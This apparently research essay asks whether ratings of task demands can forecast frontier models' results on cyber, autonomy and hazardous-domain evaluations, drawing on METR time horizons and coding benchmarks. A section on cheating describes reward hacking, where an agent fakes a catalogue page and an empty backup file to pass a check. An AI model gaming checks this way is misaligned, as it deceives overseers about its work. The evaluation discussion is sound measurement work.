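CyberGym is a better candidate because it is much larger. Mythos Preview scored 83% on it and the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67%, which leaves roughly 250 and 500 failures to explain, respectively. However, the tasks all have the same format, so their demand profiles may be too similar to be very useful. Scores on newer tests are also rising toward the maximum. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, reports that the model scored 89.6% on CVE Rediscovery, a test named after the public catalogue of known software flaws, up from 78.3% for its predecessor,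 Mythos 5.1.

A test can have many trials but few distinct tasks. Anthropic's Firefox test starts from 50 groups of crashes and gives the model five trials on each, 250 in all. In nearly every successful run, Mythos Preview used the same two bugs, whichever group it had started from. Treating the 250 trials as separate tasks would greatly overstate the evidence.

Anthropic then removed those two bugs, which should have made the test harder or left its difficulty unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, did better without them. Anthropic tentatively suggests that Sonnet had recognised the bugs as promising but couldn't exploit them, and searched more widely once they were gone. A fixed demand level can't represent this, because how hard a task is for a model depends partly on the approach it takes.

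### Security levels or general scales?

Cyber-specific measures may already contain most of the information needed for a forecast. In 2024, first-solve time alone was a very good predictor, and an expert can estimate a task's length or expertise level without 18 rubrics. Bean and colleagues also suspected that general profiles help less when all questions come from one field. It would therefore be useful to compare a forecast based on human time and expertise level with one that also includes the general scales.

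A cyber-specific approach can rate difficulty on more than one dimension. *PACEbench* (2025) builds its tests around the difficulty of the vulnerability, the complexity of the environment and the presence of defences. The general scales have no obvious place for defences, although mind modelling covers part of the problem. Its level 3 examples include choosing a hiding place by imagining where the seeker will look, and an intruder avoiding a human defender has to reason similarly. AISI's current ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they would rate near 0 for mind modelling. AISI plans to add defenders because it expects undefended ranges to stop distinguishing between the best models. The annotator would need to know about the defenders, since the model's instructions might not mention them.

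General scales are more useful when an evaluator wants to know why a model failed. In July 2026, AISI reported that the open model GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of the 32-step range about as efficiently as Claude Opus 4.6, then stalled. AISI notes that such results don't show whether a model lacks the security skill for the next step or the ability to keep planning over a long task. Mythos Preview's early failures on another range, Cooling Tower, are a similar case. AISI built that range to test attacks on industrial control systems, but the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so its failure gave little evidence of how well it could attack industrial systems.

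A demand profile for each step could help separate these explanations. If models tend to stall where the knowledge demand jumps, a lack of security knowledge is the more likely cause. If they stall late in the range, at steps no more demanding than those they have already passed, the length of the task is a better explanation. AISI already assigns a difficulty level to each flag in one of its ranges, so rating individual steps would be a modest extension. But none of the 18 scales covers planning, so they could identify a knowledge gap more directly than a planning failure.

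An evaluator could also change one demand and see whether performance changes. For example, web search should help a model that is held back by missing knowledge. When Zhang and colleagues added web search in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than with the standard scaffold, while GPT-4o did worse. But using search also requires the model to choose queries and ignore irrelevant results, so the experiment changes more than one demand.

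General scales could also make scores from different tests easier to compare. On CyScenarioBench, Anthropic lists 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but notes that each company's scores come from a unique set of tasks. The difference may reflect the models, the tasks or both. If one annotator rated both sets with access to the files and solutions, evaluators could at least compare the models on tasks with similar demand profiles. Expertise levels could do the same if both companies used the same definitions, and they would take much less work to assign.

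## Do the scales capture what makes autonomy tasks hard?

Autonomy tasks are long jobs that a model does by itself with tools, such as adding a feature to a program, running a machine-learning experiment, or renting a server and keeping it running. An annotator who has the files and solution for a capture-the-flag puzzle can see most of what makes it hard. Autonomy tasks are harder to rate this way because some of the difficulty only appears once the agent starts work.

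### A task that changes as the agent works

In the village library task, the agent has to move a catalogue to a new server, set up a nightly backup and fix a search page that keeps crashing. Suppose one agent copies the old database before changing anything. When a command goes wrong, that agent restores the copy and loses ten minutes. Another agent works on the original, scrambles the author names in 3,000 records, and has to reconstruct them from a half-readable log. Both agents got the same instructions, but the careless one now has a much harder task. The scaffold can also change the demands. If it deletes old command output to save space, the agent has to keep good notes.

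A DeLeAn rating gives the written task one fixed level on each scale. But the levels are defined by the share of people who would succeed, which also depends on whether people recover from their mistakes. An evaluator could in principle find the library task's overall difficulty by having many people attempt it, but getting the right levels from a page of instructions is much harder.

Zhou and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem. They see better evaluation on ordinary benchmarks as a prerequisite for interactive and adaptive tests, and scales for planning and execution are still to come.

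### What the missing scales would rate

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, and sorted them by cause. The last column of the table lists the existing scale that seems closest to each cause.

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 | Closest scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 | None |
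| Errors in reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 | Logical and quantitative reasoning |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 | None |
| Repeating actions that had failed | 12 | 2 | Critical thinking processes, in part |
| Other | 1 | 1 | None |

Only seven of o1's failures clearly fall under existing scales, and o1 gave up too early in half of its failures. The sample is small, and both models are old, so current agents may fail for other reasons.

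Giving up may also have little to do with ability. A model might be able to finish a job but tend to stop when progress is slow. That would be a propensity, which a rating of the task can't measure. But some tasks probably lead models to give up more often than others do. Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information without being told to.

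An execution scale could therefore rate how hard it is to notice and repair a mistake. In the library task, a broken search page is obvious, which might be level 1. A backup that fails silently might be level 3 or 4, because the agent has to think to test it by restoring a copy. A planning scale could rate how many later steps depend on a decision and how hard it is to reverse. Choosing the catalogue's database format would rate higher than choosing a folder name. Prunty and colleagues' planning rubric provides little evidence about long agent tasks, because they applied it only to benchmark questions.

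### Difficulty measured in hours

METR, the nonprofit whose method Petrov and Volkov used for capture-the-flag puzzles, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Its main result for each model is a time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

To calculate it, Kwa and colleagues first timed skilled professionals, who made more than 800 attempts lasting 2,529 hours in total. The 170 tasks included picking out a type of file from four file names, which took 3 seconds, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, which took 8 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. For 21 tasks without such times, they used estimates.

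AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers counted each attempt as a pass or a failure. Finally, they fitted a logistic curve to each agent's results:

*P*(success) = σ(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the agent's time horizon and *β* is the steepness of the curve. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks four to six times shorter than their time horizon. With a factor of five, a model with a two-hour horizon has an 80% chance on a 24-minute task and a 20% chance on a ten-hour task.

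Zhou and colleagues fit the same kind of curve to estimate a model's ability from demand levels. In both methods, a task's difficulty doesn't depend on which models attempt it. Each volume level covers a tenfold range of human time, so an evaluator can convert METR's horizons into volume levels.

| Model | Time horizon | Confidence interval | Volume level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes | 2 |
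| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes | 3 |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | About one work week | Not given | 5+ |

METR (2026) published the first four estimates in January, using an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a post by a METR staff member. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), an article on that update, gives the figure for GPT-6 Astra and reports that the longest horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the best models gain one volume level a year.

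The estimates are least certain for the longest tasks. In the January set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest, so its method here depends on judgement much as a volume rating does. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning that measurements above 16 hours, which happens to be where volume level 5 begins, were unreliable with the tasks METR had. The November update added much longer tasks.

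### How volume differs from METR's times

Repetition can raise a task's volume level without raising its METR time. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Rated by total working time, the set would get a 5+ for volume. That rating makes sense when only a perfect set of answers counts, because a model that gets 99% of the problems right has a chance of about 1 in 23,000 of getting all thousand right. But the volume level doesn't measure whether each step depends on earlier ones. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Evaluators worried about autonomous operation should care more about length that comes from dependent steps like these.

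The two measures also differ in what they assume the person knows. METR's testers usually get the same instructions as the agent and have to work out the rest themselves, while the volume rubric assumes that the person already has the necessary skills and information. When Kwa and colleagues tested people on repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A volume rating is probably closer to the maintainers' time, so it could make such a task look about one level easier than it is for an agent.

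A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may not always add the same amount of difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A random forest trained on volume levels could learn this pattern from the results, but the formula that subtracts demands from abilities treats both increases as one level.

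### What could 17 more scales add?

Kwa and colleagues found that human time alone accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success rates. But their tasks took people anywhere from one second to 30 hours, and almost any sensible measure of difficulty would predict success rates well over such a wide range.

Time is a much weaker predictor of success among tasks of similar length. METR tested an agent using GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always passed about a third of the tasks, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A forecast based on time alone would give it a roughly 50% chance of passing each task. If the other scales are worth the effort, they should help separate the tasks the agent always passes from the ones it always fails. METR could check this because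 it has the results and the private task files.

Kwa and colleagues scored longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, including whether a task is novel, limits the agent's resources or takes place in a changing environment. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. This is some evidence that it helps to rate tasks on more than how long they take. It is weaker evidence for these particular scales, because the atypicality scale overlaps only with novelty, and none of the 18 scales covers limited resources or a changing environment.

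Tasks that require judgement may show a larger gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The critical thinking scale may cover part of what these tasks require, but the ADeLe battery can't show whether it does because all its questions have objectively right answers.

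Success also varies widely across real research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's own researchers use agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). The coding tasks may be longer. If they aren't, a demand profile might explain a difference that a single time horizon doesn't show.

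*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that METR's benchmark makes agents look far more capable than they are at real work. Naam calculates that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is 33 times as long when extrapolated from METR's results as in OpenAI's internal data, and 41 times as long as in Google's. Either gap is about one and a half volume levels. The comparison is rough, because Naam converts scores on a general index of AI capability into these task lengths, and real requests may include some that nobody could complete. Still, tests at the research group Epoch AI also suggest that benchmark results can overstate agents' abilities. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees on the group's real work tasks.

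### Demands in the finished code

For software tasks, some of the hidden difficulty becomes visible once someone has written a solution. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, examined 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks in which agents change existing Python code. Each task has a reference solution, and the researchers describe it on three axes:

- Spread is how widely the change is distributed across files and folders.
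- Novelty is the number of added lines divided by the number of added and removed lines together.
- Centrality combines how closely the changed code is connected to the rest of the program, how often developers have recently changed it, and how large and complex it is.

One measure of spread is entropy, which shows how evenly a change is divided between files:

*H* = −(1 / log₂ *n*) × Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

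Here *n* is the number of files and *p*ₖ is the share of changed lines in file *k*. A change split equally between two files scores 1, while one split 90 to 10 scores 0.47. A change to a single file scores 0.

Six agents, three using Claude models and three using Qwen models, attempted every task, for a total of 14,922 runs. For all six, successful runs tended to involve changes with lower spread and centrality. Failures were relatively common at medium novelty, where a change mixes additions and removals. The associations were modest, ranging from 0.14 to 0.35 on a measure of strength from 0 to 1, and entropy had the strongest association for every agent.

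Shayanfar and colleagues found these associations across a pooled set of tasks and didn't use them to predict results. They also didn't adjust for which benchmark a task came from, and one benchmark supplied more than half the tasks, so some of the pattern may come from differences between the benchmarks.

Even so, the axes contain information that the prompt often lacks. Suppose a library wants its software to show the return date on loan receipts and to use the borrower's time zone for all dates. The two requests are about equally short, and an annotator might give them similar levels. But the receipt change might need one new line of code, while the time zone change might affect code that forty other parts of the program use. The reference solutions would make this difference obvious, but they wouldn't show what kind of thinking the changes require. The axes also can't describe a task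 that nobody has solved.

Shayanfar and colleagues also measured what the agents did, including how many files they opened and changed. These results depend heavily on the agent. Claude Opus 4.6 changed about as many files as the reference solution in 54% of its successful runs, while the Qwen agents changed more than twice as many in 60% to 70% of theirs. The number of files changed therefore reflects how an agent works as well as what the task demands.

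Records of agents' behaviour can still be useful. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) added recorded runs to item response theory. On four software benchmarks, this gave better estimates of agents' full scores from a few tasks than earlier versions of the theory did. But if an evaluator set demand levels from agents' runs, the levels might change whenever a new agent arrived, and the scales would then lose one of their main advantages over item response theory. Recordings of people doing the tasks would avoid this problem and also show dead ends and recoveries, which don't appear in a finished solution.

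### Passes that come from cheating

Demand levels can't properly explain success if some recorded successes are false. Agents sometimes pass an automatic check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose the script that checks the library task searches the catalogue for one particular book and confirms that a backup file exists. An agent could put up a page that lists only that book and save an empty file under the right name. The script would record a pass, but the library would have no catalogue or backup.

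False passes like this can distort an ability estimate considerably. Suppose a model honestly passes 80% of tasks at volume level 3, 50% at level 4 and 20% at level 5. If it also cheats past the check on a quarter of the tasks it would otherwise fail, its recorded pass rates are 85%, 62.5% and 40%. The level at which it seems to succeed half the time rises from 4 to 4.5, which makes its time horizon look about three times as long. Demand levels would also predict passes less well, because whether a check has a loophole may be unrelated to how hard the honest work is.

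METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs that may involve cheating. Staff flag others by hand, and several people review the flagged runs before they decide the final scores. Cheating that these checks miss would still count as success. For its January 2026 task set, METR also changed or removed some tasks that were easy to cheat on.

It isn't obvious how an evaluator should score the cheating they find. In the example, 100 attempts at level 5 would include 20 honest passes, 20 false ones and 60 failures. Counting the false passes as failures gives a pass rate of 20%, which is the model's true rate. Leaving them out gives 25%, which is too high because the model only cheated where it would have failed. But if a model also cheats on tasks it could have done honestly, counting every false pass as a failure makes it look less able than it is. When practical, it is better to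 close the loophole and run the task again. The rate of cheating is worth reporting separately, since it is evidence of what the model tends to do.

Annotators should also see the scoring script. If an empty file is enough to pass the backup check, far more people could pass it than could set up a working backup. By the definition of a demand level, the task as scored is then easier than the task as written, so an annotator who reads only the instructions will rate it too high.

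## Do demand profiles predict which hazardous tasks a model will pass?

No known study uses the 18 DeLeAn scales to forecast results on hazardous-domain tasks. The nearest evidence comes from forecasts of how AI agents perform on coding, security and general computer tasks. These forecasts are based on other descriptions of the tasks, such as ratings designed for software, counts of files and changed lines, or statistical properties of the text. They can show whether such descriptions help predict an agent's success, but not whether the DeLeAn scales would do as well.

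### Forecasts for coding agents

*Agent psychometrics*, from April 2026, comes closest to Zhou and colleagues' method, because language models rate each task with written rubrics. It uses 15 features, mostly on scales from 1 to 5. A few, such as atypicality and logical reasoning, have names similar to those of DeLeAn scales, but the features are different and their definitions are specific to programming. Claude Opus 4.6 rated 12 of the features after reading the problem statement, the tests and a reference solution. GPT-5.4 rated the other three, including how widely the fix was likely to spread, after exploring a working copy of the code.

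The forecasts use item response theory, with the agent's ability split into two parts:

*P*(success) = σ(*M* + *S* − *D*)

Here *M* is the language model's ability, *S* is the scaffold's ability and *D* is the task's difficulty. With *M* at 1, *S* at 0.5 and *D* at 2, the chance of success is 38%. Raising *S* to 1.5 would increase it to 62%. The researchers first estimated the abilities and difficulties from many agents' results, then fitted a linear formula that predicts *D* from the 15 ratings. For a new task, the formula estimates its difficulty before any agent has attempted it.

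Splitting ability into a model part and a scaffold part worked well on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The AUROC was 0.93 for combinations of model and scaffold that were missing from the training data. But the training data included each model and each scaffold in other combinations, so this doesn't help with a newly released model.

New tasks were harder to predict. The table shows the AUROC as the rating models received more information. "Agent's average" means forecasting the same success rate for every task an agent attempts. "Results known" is an upper limit from a statistical model that was given the outcomes in advance.

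| Benchmark | Agent's average | Problem statement | Plus state of the code | Plus tests | Plus solution | Results known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| GSO | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

How much the extra information helped varied widely by benchmark. On GSO, where the agent has to make a program faster, ratings based on the problem statement alone did no better than the agent's average, and most of the gain came from adding the solution. On Terminal-Bench, everything beyond the problem statement added only 0.01. Terminal-Bench tasks are done on the command line, so they probably resemble the village library job more than the others do. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who has to rate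 such jobs from the instructions, although the Terminal-Bench prompts also included the benchmark's own label of easy, medium or hard.

When the researchers held back a whole benchmark, the AUROC was 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.74 on GSO. Forecasts based only on each model's average success rate scored 0.57 and 0.64. *Agent psychometrics* recommends treating forecasts for a new benchmark as a coarse first estimate. Even these results may be slightly too good, because the researchers chose the 15 features for their usefulness on the same four benchmarks.

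The forecasts use one difficulty value per task, so they rank the tasks in the same order for every agent. They can't predict that a model with wide knowledge but poor planning will pass one task and fail another while a second model does the reverse. Demand profiles could in principle predict this. The study is therefore better evidence for rating tasks in advance than for using 18 separate scales.

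### Changing the difficulty on purpose

These results are correlations, so tasks with complicated solutions may be hard for some other reason. An experiment can test this by changing some properties of a task and keeping the rest the same. *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this for security tasks where an agent must find and repair hidden weaknesses in a program. Specialised AI agents wrote the programs, which let the researchers choose the size and complexity of each one.

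Researchers made 30 sets of three tasks. The tasks in each set had the same type of weakness and kind of software, but one had easy settings, one medium and one hard. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted every task five times and passed 44.0% of its attempts at the easy versions, 27.3% at the medium ones and 13.3% at the hard ones. In 73.3% of the sets, the results followed the intended order exactly, which would happen in about one set in six if the order were random. The settings are counts of things like lines of code, connected modules and planted weaknesses, not levels on the DeLeAn scales. Still, the experiment is good evidence that researchers can set the difficulty of security tasks before any model attempts them.

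Luo and colleagues also changed one group of settings at a time. Making the weaknesses more numerous and complex lowered the pass rate by 13.3 percentage points, the largest effect of any group. The agent passes only if it repairs every weakness, so some of this effect probably comes from the greater volume of work. The experiment doesn't show whether a security task gets harder when it requires more knowledge or better reasoning but no more work.

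### A good AUROC with no information about the tasks

Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, tested forecasts on a wider range of tasks. (A rollout is an agent's attempt at a task.) Their data cover 497 agents and 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. The benchmarks include Cybench and three of METR's task sets, but none covers hazardous biology.

Their features included measures of models' uncertainty instead of rubric ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its reasoning about each task, and smaller models then read this text. The researchers measured how uncertain the smaller models were at each point about what would come next. This uncertainty, called entropy, is low when one continuation is almost certain and high when many are about equally likely. The full set of features also included the structure of the task description, a numerical representation of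 the reasoning's meaning and some facts about the benchmark.

Krsteski and Meyer compared the predicted order of difficulty within each benchmark with the order they estimated from agents' results. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.40 when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmark, but only 0.23 when it included none.

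In a separate comparison of four prediction methods, the best one on unseen benchmarks ordered pairs of tasks correctly only 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Random forests, which Zhou and colleagues mainly use, did best on known benchmarks and worst on unseen ones, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.13. Linear regression had correlations of 0.45 and 0.30. This pattern may not hold for demand levels, which are far fewer than the 217 inputs used in that comparison, but it is a good reason to try a simpler method alongside random forests.

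Krsteski and Meyer also show that the AUROC can be misleading when it combines many agents. Suppose a strong agent passes 80% of a set of tasks and a weak agent passes 20%. A predictor with no information about the tasks can forecast 0.8 for every attempt by the strong agent and 0.2 for every attempt by the weak one. A randomly chosen success probably came from the strong agent, and a randomly chosen failure from the weak one, so the AUROC is 0.80 even though the forecasts don't distinguish between tasks.

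In their data, assigning every task the same difficulty gives an AUROC of 0.715. Assigning each task the average difficulty of its benchmark gives 0.806, but still can't distinguish between tasks from the same benchmark. An AUROC of 0.8 across many agents may therefore contain no information about individual tasks. *Agent psychometrics* allows for this by reporting the agent's average as a baseline. Its task features added 0.06 to 0.13 to that baseline, and this gain is a better measure of their value than the full AUROC.

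### Does this problem affect ADeLe?

Zhou and colleagues train a separate random forest as the assessor for each model, so differences between models can't raise the AUROC. A forest that gave every question the same forecast would have an AUROC of 0.5. Their work therefore has no equivalent of the 0.715 result.

Differences between benchmarks can still raise the AUROC. Suppose a single model passes 80% of the questions in one benchmark and 20% in another of the same size. If the forecasts depend only on which benchmark a question comes from, the AUROC is again 0.80 overall, but 0.5 within each benchmark. The ADeLe battery combines 20 benchmarks of unequal difficulty, and a forest could often identify a benchmark from its typical mix of demands. The size of this effect in ADeLe is unknown, and the 0.806 from Krsteski and Meyer can't be used as an estimate because it also reflects differences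 between agents.

Predictions from word embeddings were accurate on familiar benchmarks but failed on unseen ones, which suggests that knowing which benchmark a task comes from helps prediction considerably. Predictions from demand levels still had an AUROC of 0.75 on unseen benchmarks, so the levels must also contain information that applies across benchmarks.

It is less clear how much of that 0.75 comes from ranking questions within a benchmark. If the calculation combines several unseen benchmarks, a forest can score well just by predicting that one is harder overall. That is a real success, but an evaluator with a single biology suite wants to know which of its questions the model will fail. Zhou and colleagues could check this by calculating the AUROC within each benchmark and averaging the results.

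The same problem can arise with a single agent. In *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) analysed 45,769 software repair tasks that one agent had attempted, usually several times each. They described the tasks with 54 automatic measurements, none of them a DeLeAn scale. Together, these measurements predicted whether the agent would succeed at least once with an AUROC of 0.863. Measurements of the reference solution alone gave 0.846, those of the code repository alone 0.839, and those of the prompt alone 0.599.

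The repository result is probably inflated. Measurements such as the number of files and folders are nearly the same for all tasks from one repository, so they can identify the repository but can hardly distinguish its tasks. There were about 29 tasks per repository, and Al-Haque and Johnson assigned tasks to the training and test data individually, so most repositories were probably in both. The predictor could then learn how often the agent succeeded in each repository. Putting all of a repository's tasks in the same set would show how much of the accuracy remains.

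The low result for prompts is also only weak evidence against rating tasks from their instructions, because the prompt measurements were mostly grammatical, such as the number of pronouns per sentence. An annotator with a rubric instead judges what the instructions require.

### Why a single suite is a hard test

A hazardous-domain suite usually covers one field and a fairly narrow range of difficulty, which can make good ratings look poor. Suppose a model passes 90% of tasks at level 1, 70% at level 2, 50% at level 3, 30% at level 4 and 10% at level 5. On a battery with the same number of tasks at each level, ranking the tasks by level gives an AUROC of 0.82. On a suite split equally between levels 3 and 4, the same model and equally good ratings give only 0.60. Bean and colleagues suspected that profiles could help less when all the questions come from one field, and this may be one reason.

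Human time was also a weaker guide among METR tasks of similar length, and the same may be true of Cybench puzzles. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated each task's difficulty from models' passes and failures, without using the DeLeAn scales or any other task features. On METR's full range of tasks, this difficulty explained 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time. *BRIDGE* then used this relationship to infer human times for Cybench puzzles. The inferred times explained only 45% of the variation in first-solve times, although 92.3% were between half and double the real time. Both results make sense if the puzzles' solve times didn't vary much. The researchers excluded every puzzle that no model solved, which probably removed most of the slow ones.

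Small suites also make the AUROC imprecise. A standard approximation for its standard error (SE) is:

SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₂ − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*n*₁*n*₂)

Here *A* is the AUROC, *n*₁ is the number of passes and *n*₂ is the number of failures. *Q*₁ is *A*/(2 − *A*), and *Q*₂ is 2*A*²/(1 + *A*). With 20 passes, 20 failures and an AUROC of 0.75, the standard error is about 0.08. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.90, so the forecasts could be anywhere from barely useful to excellent.

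Some suites are even smaller. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), one agent solved 7 of 17 challenges. An AUROC of 0.75 on those results would have an interval from 0.50 to 1.00. The same study found that agents did best on challenges with low complexity and little interaction with the environment. This is plausible, but 17 challenges are too few to show which demands made the other challenges hard.

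Showing that one set of forecasts is better than another takes many more tasks. On unseen ordinary benchmarks, the full set of DeLeAn scales beat a single difficulty rating by about 0.05 AUROC. If the true AUROCs on a hazardous suite were 0.75 and 0.70, and the two estimates had a correlation of 0.5, an evaluator would need roughly 400 passes and 400 failures for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Testing more models on the same tasks would help less than adding tasks, because models tend to fail the same ones.

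### Designing a fair test

A fair test needs a suite on which current models both pass and fail many tasks. Two new sets of security tasks would suit this. *CWE-bench* (2026) has 250 tasks and estimates that the strongest agent has less than an even chance of passing each of 66 of them. The best agent passed 100 of the 353 tasks in the collection by Luo and colleagues, so an AUROC of 0.75 would have an interval from about 0.69 to 0.81. Both sets are about defending software, so the results might not apply fully to attacks, although attackers also need to find weaknesses. An evaluator could combine several suites to get closer to 800 tasks, but should calculate the AUROC within each suite before averaging.

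The evaluator should finish the ratings and forecasts before any model attempts the tasks. They could then publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, so that others could later confirm it was unchanged without learning anything about secret tasks. The annotator should rate each task twice, once from the instructions alone and once with the files, tests and solution. The difference in forecast accuracy between the two sets of ratings would show how much the hidden material matters in that domain.

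The forecasts should not use any results from the suite itself. One version of the test could train each forest on a model's answers to the ADeLe battery, where the model works without tools. Another could train it on the same model's results on other hazardous suites, with the same scaffold. If only the second version worked, the scales would describe the tasks well enough, but ADeLe results would poorly predict the model's performance as an agent.

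Good forecasts should also beat simpler ones. The table lists four comparisons and what a clear win over each would show.

| Forecast to beat | Information it uses | What a clear win would show |
|---|---|---|
| Suite average | The model's pass rate on the whole suite | The ratings can separate tasks within the suite |
| Human time | How long people need, measured or estimated | The ratings contain more than task length |
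| Single difficulty rating | One rating from the same annotator, with the same files | The 18 rubrics are worth the extra work |
| Average of the 18 levels | One number for each demand profile | It matters which demands are high |

The suite average is perfectly calibrated because it forecasts the suite's overall pass rate for every task, but its AUROC is 0.5. A low calibration error alone therefore doesn't show that forecasts are useful. The evaluator should also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, with a pass counted as 1 and a failure as 0. If a model passes half the suite, the suite average scores 0.25, and useful forecasts should score lower.

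The test should include several current models with different strengths and report the AUROC for each separately. The most informative forecasts would be those in which each of two models passes a task that the other fails. For example, the profiles might predict that a model trained for the life sciences will pass a particular biology task and fail a particular cyber task, while a coding model does the reverse. A single difficulty rating can't predict this, so if such forecasts were often right, they would be strong evidence for separate scales.

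Some failures have little to do with a task's demands. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* found that predictions improved when they combined models' abilities with their propensities, such as risk aversion. The researchers designed the tasks to be easy and to expose these propensities, so the improvement may be smaller on hazardous tasks. But models refuse some hazardous tasks and give up on others, and evaluators should record these cases separately from ordinary failures.

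Faulty tasks are another problem. Krsteski and Meyer suggest looking for them among the tasks whose actual difficulty is furthest from the prediction. Their examples are two software tasks that OpenAI had already audited. One lacked necessary information and was much harder than predicted, while the other, which models had probably seen in training, was easier. Two known cases don't prove that the method works, but trying it would take little effort. The evaluator should set the rules for excluding faulty tasks in advance, to avoid the temptation to exclude tasks just because their difficulty was predicted badly.

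A small research group should be able to afford a first test on defensive security tasks. Luo and colleagues estimate that running nine models with two scaffolds once on all 353 tasks costs about $5,000. Rating those tasks on 18 scales would take 6,354 ratings, or twice that to rate them with and without the hidden material. Even the doubled number is far fewer than the original battery needed.

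## What could demand profiles add to a judgement about a danger threshold?

Even a perfect forecast of which tasks a model will pass wouldn't be enough to decide whether the model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. AI companies make that decision with capability thresholds, which are written descriptions of things a model might become able to do. Once a model can do one of these things, the company must have the protections set out in its safety framework in place.

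### How companies reach a verdict

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 applies two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to produce and use such weapons. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons, and a model crosses it if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached the lower threshold but judged that it had not crossed CB-2.

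Someone judging by test scores alone might have reached a different verdict. One automated test requires predictions about RNA sequences from a small set of measurements. Mythos 5.1's average score was above the 90th percentile of the 57 people with strong machine learning and biology skills who have taken the test, and one of its eight runs beat the top person. Anthropic calls such tests necessary but not sufficient.

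Anthropic gave a lot of weight to exercises in which people worked with the model. In one, on protecting a crop from disease, graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of general biologists from those of plant specialists when both groups used the model. But participants across the exercises also reported weaknesses in the model that, in Anthropic's view, rule out CB-2. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside analysis, also finds that the verdict depends mostly on what people observed. Such verdicts can be close, and Anthropic called its CB-2 judgement on the previous model, Mythos 5, much less clear than earlier ones.

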